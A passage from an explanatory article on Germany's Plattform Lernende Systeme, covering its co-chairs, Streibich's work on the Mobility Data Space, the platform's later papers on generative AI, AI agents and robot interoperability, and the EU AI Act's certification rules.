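Stark-Watzinger became research minister in December 2021, more than three months before Streibich left the presidency, so they probably shared the chair briefly. It is unclear whether they ever led a meeting together. A new minister does not always become co-chair at once. When Bär took over in 2025, the platform named Stark-Watzinger as her predecessor, although Cem Özdemir had run the ministry from November 2024 until May 2025.

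acatech's undated web page about the platform can't settle the matter, because it pairs Streibich, as a "former" president, with Karliczek, who had left the ministry before he left the presidency.

Ploss stayed for less than nine months. acatech (2022) announced on 13 December that he had resigned for family reasons and that Wörner, the other president, would remain in office. Wörner represented the academy's scientific members, so the co-chair passed from business back to science. Eckert, also a scientist, heads a Fraunhofer institute for IT security and had belonged to the platform's working group on security, law and ethics since 2017.

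On the day of the resignation, the platform also presented its progress report for 2022. acatech's press release, *With AI to sustainable growth* (2022), quotes Ploss as co-chair on getting people "excited" about a future shaped with AI. Nearly the same sentences appear in German under Wörner's name in the foreword to the report itself, *Mit KI zu Innovation und nachhaltigem Wachstum*. Staff may have drafted the text for Ploss and changed the name in the report when he resigned. Whatever the explanation, this is another reason to be cautious about Streibich's quotations in press releases.

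### acatech's account of Streibich's record

In its March 2022 announcement, acatech credited Streibich with putting innovation and technology sovereignty "at the centre of the public and policy agenda". Manfred Rauhmeier, the academy's managing director, said that Streibich had given important input to acatech's publications on digital sovereignty and resilience during the pandemic. He also praised Streibich for getting public and private partners to found the Mobility Data Space, a marketplace for traffic and vehicle data, and to cooperate there before competing.

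An academy would be expected to praise a departing president, so the general compliments are weak evidence of Streibich's influence. The Mobility Data Space is a more concrete achievement because it led to a company with partners and a budget. acatech did not mention his work as co-chair of the platform, which suggests that it saw the role as a minor part of his presidency.

Streibich remained a permanent guest of acatech's executive board, where he was to work on digital sovereignty and data spaces. He also became chair of the Mobility Data Space's supervisory board. His deputy there was Frank Riemensperger, who was still on the platform's steering committee.

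### The Mobility Data Space

The federal transport ministry had commissioned acatech to develop the data space. In May 2021, while Streibich was president, acatech founded the non-profit DRM Datenraum Mobilität GmbH to run it, as the academy announced in *Vernetzter Verkehr* (2021). The company's articles require it to spend its income on covering costs and improving the service. Several federal states and more companies joined as partners that October.

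Participants exchange data directly with one another, without storing it in a central cloud. A carmaker, for example, might offer readings that show where roads are slippery. A map company that wants to warn drivers can find the offer and agree on terms with the carmaker, which then sends it the data. Streibich argued that Germany could keep its independence in mobility services only if all the industry's companies worked together. He wanted the data space to be open to anyone who shared data securely and fairly under European law.

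This was close to what the steering committee had proposed in 2020, when it named mobility as an example of a field where data spaces could start. Bitkom's *Daten, die bewegen* (2025) dates the project's beginnings to 2019, the year before the committee's paper, so the committee did not start it.

Bitkom, the trade association on whose executive committee Streibich had once sat, concluded that the data space had only partly met the original expectation that it would become a central hub for mobility data. Potential suppliers and users of data often did not know of each other, and many companies were unaware of data spaces or saw little value in them. Bitkom also thought the operator had taken on too many tasks, from technical infrastructure to its own events.

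Another difficulty was that the Mobility Data Space overlapped with the Mobilithek, the federal platform where transport companies and authorities publish data that the law requires them to share. The Mobility Data Space is for voluntary, commercial exchange, but companies can also voluntarily offer data under licence on the Mobilithek. Bitkom wanted the government to finance only one central platform, the Mobilithek, and wanted the Mobility Data Space to fund itself and compete with other providers.

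That could weaken one of the data space's selling points. On acatech's project page, *Mobility Data Space*, Streibich stressed that participants keep the value they create and pay "no relevant third-party charges". Charges can stay low partly because the transport ministry helps fund the data space. Without its money, participants would have to cover the costs, and companies that were already hesitant might not join.

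The data space did gain some important users. In February 2026 it agreed to cooperate with Data for Road Safety, a European group of more than 30 carmakers, technology companies and road authorities. Vehicle sensors detect dangers such as wrong-way drivers or objects on the road, and companies share the warnings through the data space almost immediately, according to the European transport association ERTICO in *DFRS strengthens EU Vision Zero efforts with MDS cooperation* (2026). BMW reported that it was already supplying data from about 8 million vehicles. Bosch was adding its first data products, including road hazard warnings, according to Transport Journal (2026).

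The BMW figure measures the supply of data, not how many other companies use or pay for it. It is compatible with Bitkom's criticism, since a data space can be useful for road safety without becoming the central hub its founders wanted. DEKRA's *Secure, Reliable Data Exchange in the Mobility Data Space* (2026) confirms that the ministry was still funding the project in June 2026. In 2022 Streibich called the project a "blueprint" for other data spaces. If other industries copy it, their data spaces may also need years of public money. It is unclear whether Streibich still chaired the supervisory board in 2026.

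### What continued after Streibich

Much of the 2020 agenda remained two years later. In her foreword to the 2022 progress report, Stark-Watzinger compared dependence on foreign AI with dependence on Russian gas and oil. She called for technological sovereignty, meaning work with international partners on equal terms rather than self-sufficiency. Ute Schmid, joint head of the technology group, presented hybrid AI as the next challenge for research.

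The complaint that too little research was put into practice also remained. The platform counted 100 new AI professorships since 2019, but found that many companies were still reluctant to use AI. In 2021, only 3.6 per cent of employees had AI skills or dealt with AI at work.

Like Streibich, Eckert wanted Germany to build on its strengths and invest mainly in AI for particular industries. Her foreword to Plattform Lernende Systeme's next progress report, *KI verantwortlich gestalten*, resembles his 2018 remarks on industrial data and domain knowledge. The platform's map of AI applications grew from almost 800 entries in July 2020 to 1,260 in September 2025.

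Most of this continuity comes from the platform's structure rather than from Streibich, because many of the same people stayed and could continue with the same subjects whoever was co-chair. Five of the steering committee's ten members from 2017 were still on it in September 2025. Infineon and Continental had kept their seats but changed their representatives. As in 2020, the committee had 14 members, eight of them from companies and none from trade unions. Six of the seven working groups still had a head who had presented the group's first topics in January 2018.

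Data spaces, the subject most closely connected with Streibich, became less prominent. None of the 14 papers the platform listed for 2024 and 2025 has them in its title. One of the papers is about "edge AI", which processes data on or near the device that collects them. Volker Tresp, co-head of the technology group with Schmid, recommended federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stay on users' own devices. Both methods let developers use data that the owners would rather not hand over, so they partly avoid the problem data spaces are meant to solve.

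### New subjects, from chatbots to agents

The largest change came from the technology. In 2020 the platform described AI systems as tools for limited tasks. By 2022 Schmid was writing about "foundation models", which can handle many different tasks after being trained on vast amounts of text, images or video. She noted that organisations in the United States and China had already achieved impressive results with them.

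The working groups then took up generative AI, and in 2024 they published papers on its use in election campaigns and on whether AI might one day replace judges. Jessica Heesen, by then joint head of the law and ethics subgroup, warned in the 2024/2025 report that people often leave decisions entirely to AI because they lack time or skills, or trust it when they shouldn't. Streibich had mostly worried that people trusted AI too little. Heesen's warning suggests that a public campaign for acceptance could do harm if it made people check AI's results less carefully.

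The platform also published a short explanation of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match human intelligence in every area. Its members were sceptical. Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning, thought that current systems did not reason logically and failed at anything new, and that making them larger would not be enough. Models have since produced new mathematical proofs, so his description of their limits is out of date. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn thought a superintelligence intent on destroying humanity was unlikely. She worried more about the power AI gives to a few people and how hard AI is to predict and control.

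In September 2026 the platform turned to AI agents in companies. *KI-Agenten in Unternehmen* (2026) describes agents that can plan a series of steps, delegate some of them, and judge and correct the results, according to the science news service idw. Employees set the goals and limits, supervise the agents and step in when a decision is uncertain or affects safety. An agent's mistake can grow as it passes through a chain of processes, so a check at the end may come too late. The group on work, which had asked in 2020 how to divide tasks between people and machines, now also had to ask how people can supervise a machine that divides up the work itself.

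The platform found that many company projects with generative AI and agents never got beyond a trial. It cited a study in which 95 per cent of companies could show no measurable return on their investment. The announcement does not name the study, so the figure is hard to check, and it may describe older systems than the ones available in 2026.

A paper on cooperation between robots followed in October. One of its examples is a fire in a chemical factory, where a drone surveys the site, a robot dog inspects hard-to-reach places and a vehicle brings material. Robots from different manufacturers often can't work together because their interfaces differ. As idw reported in *Neue Wege zur Interoperabilität von Robotern* (2026), the paper distinguishes four levels of compatibility: the connection, the data format, the meaning of the information, and an understanding of what an action will lead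 to in a given situation. Engineers have mostly relied on common standards, which take a lot of work and are often inflexible. Jürgen Beyerer, who has led the robotics group since the beginning, thought that large AI models could help with the last two levels. His group had studied robots in disasters from the start, but this use of AI models was a new proposal.

### The EU AI Act and the call for certification

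In its call for certification, which acatech publicised in *Sustainable with AI* (2020), the steering committee did not specify how critical a system must be before it needs a certificate. The European Union answered much of that question in 2024 with the AI Act, whose obligations take effect in stages.

Ruth Janal, a law professor and member of the law and ethics subgroup, explained in the 2024/2025 report that the Act defines high-risk systems mainly by where people use them, for instance in education, employment, credit scoring or border control. Software that sorts job applications therefore counts as high-risk. Janal saw it as an advantage that the definition does not depend on the type of AI, because it can outlast changes in the technology. The European Commission can also add new fields.

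Under Article 43 of the Act, however, developers of most high-risk systems in the listed fields check for themselves whether they meet the requirements. Certification by an independent body is compulsory mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed an outside check, including many medical devices. This leaves room for the voluntary certificates that the committee also had in mind. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models.

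There is no sign that the committee's paper influenced the law. The European Commission had already proposed stricter rules for high-risk AI in a white paper in February 2020, nine months before the committee's paper.

Companies in the platform had mixed feelings about the Act. Corina Apachiţe, head of AI at the car-parts supplier Aumovio and joint head of the group on business models, expected it to strengthen trust and give suppliers that follow the rules an advantage. But she feared that the extra documentation would make products more expensive and slow development so much that some would be outdated when production began. In September 2025 the health group pointed out that makers of medical devices with AI must comply with both the Act and existing medical device rules. Small companies and start-ups often lack the experts for this. In 2020 Heesen and her co-authors had given a similar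 warning about certification.

The reliability of a check depends on the test used, whoever carries it out. Wojciech Samek, a member of the technology group, described an image-recognition system that was good at identifying pictures of horses. Researchers who examined how it reached its results found that it relied on a copyright watermark that many of the horse pictures contained. An inspector who only counted correct answers on similar pictures would have approved the system.
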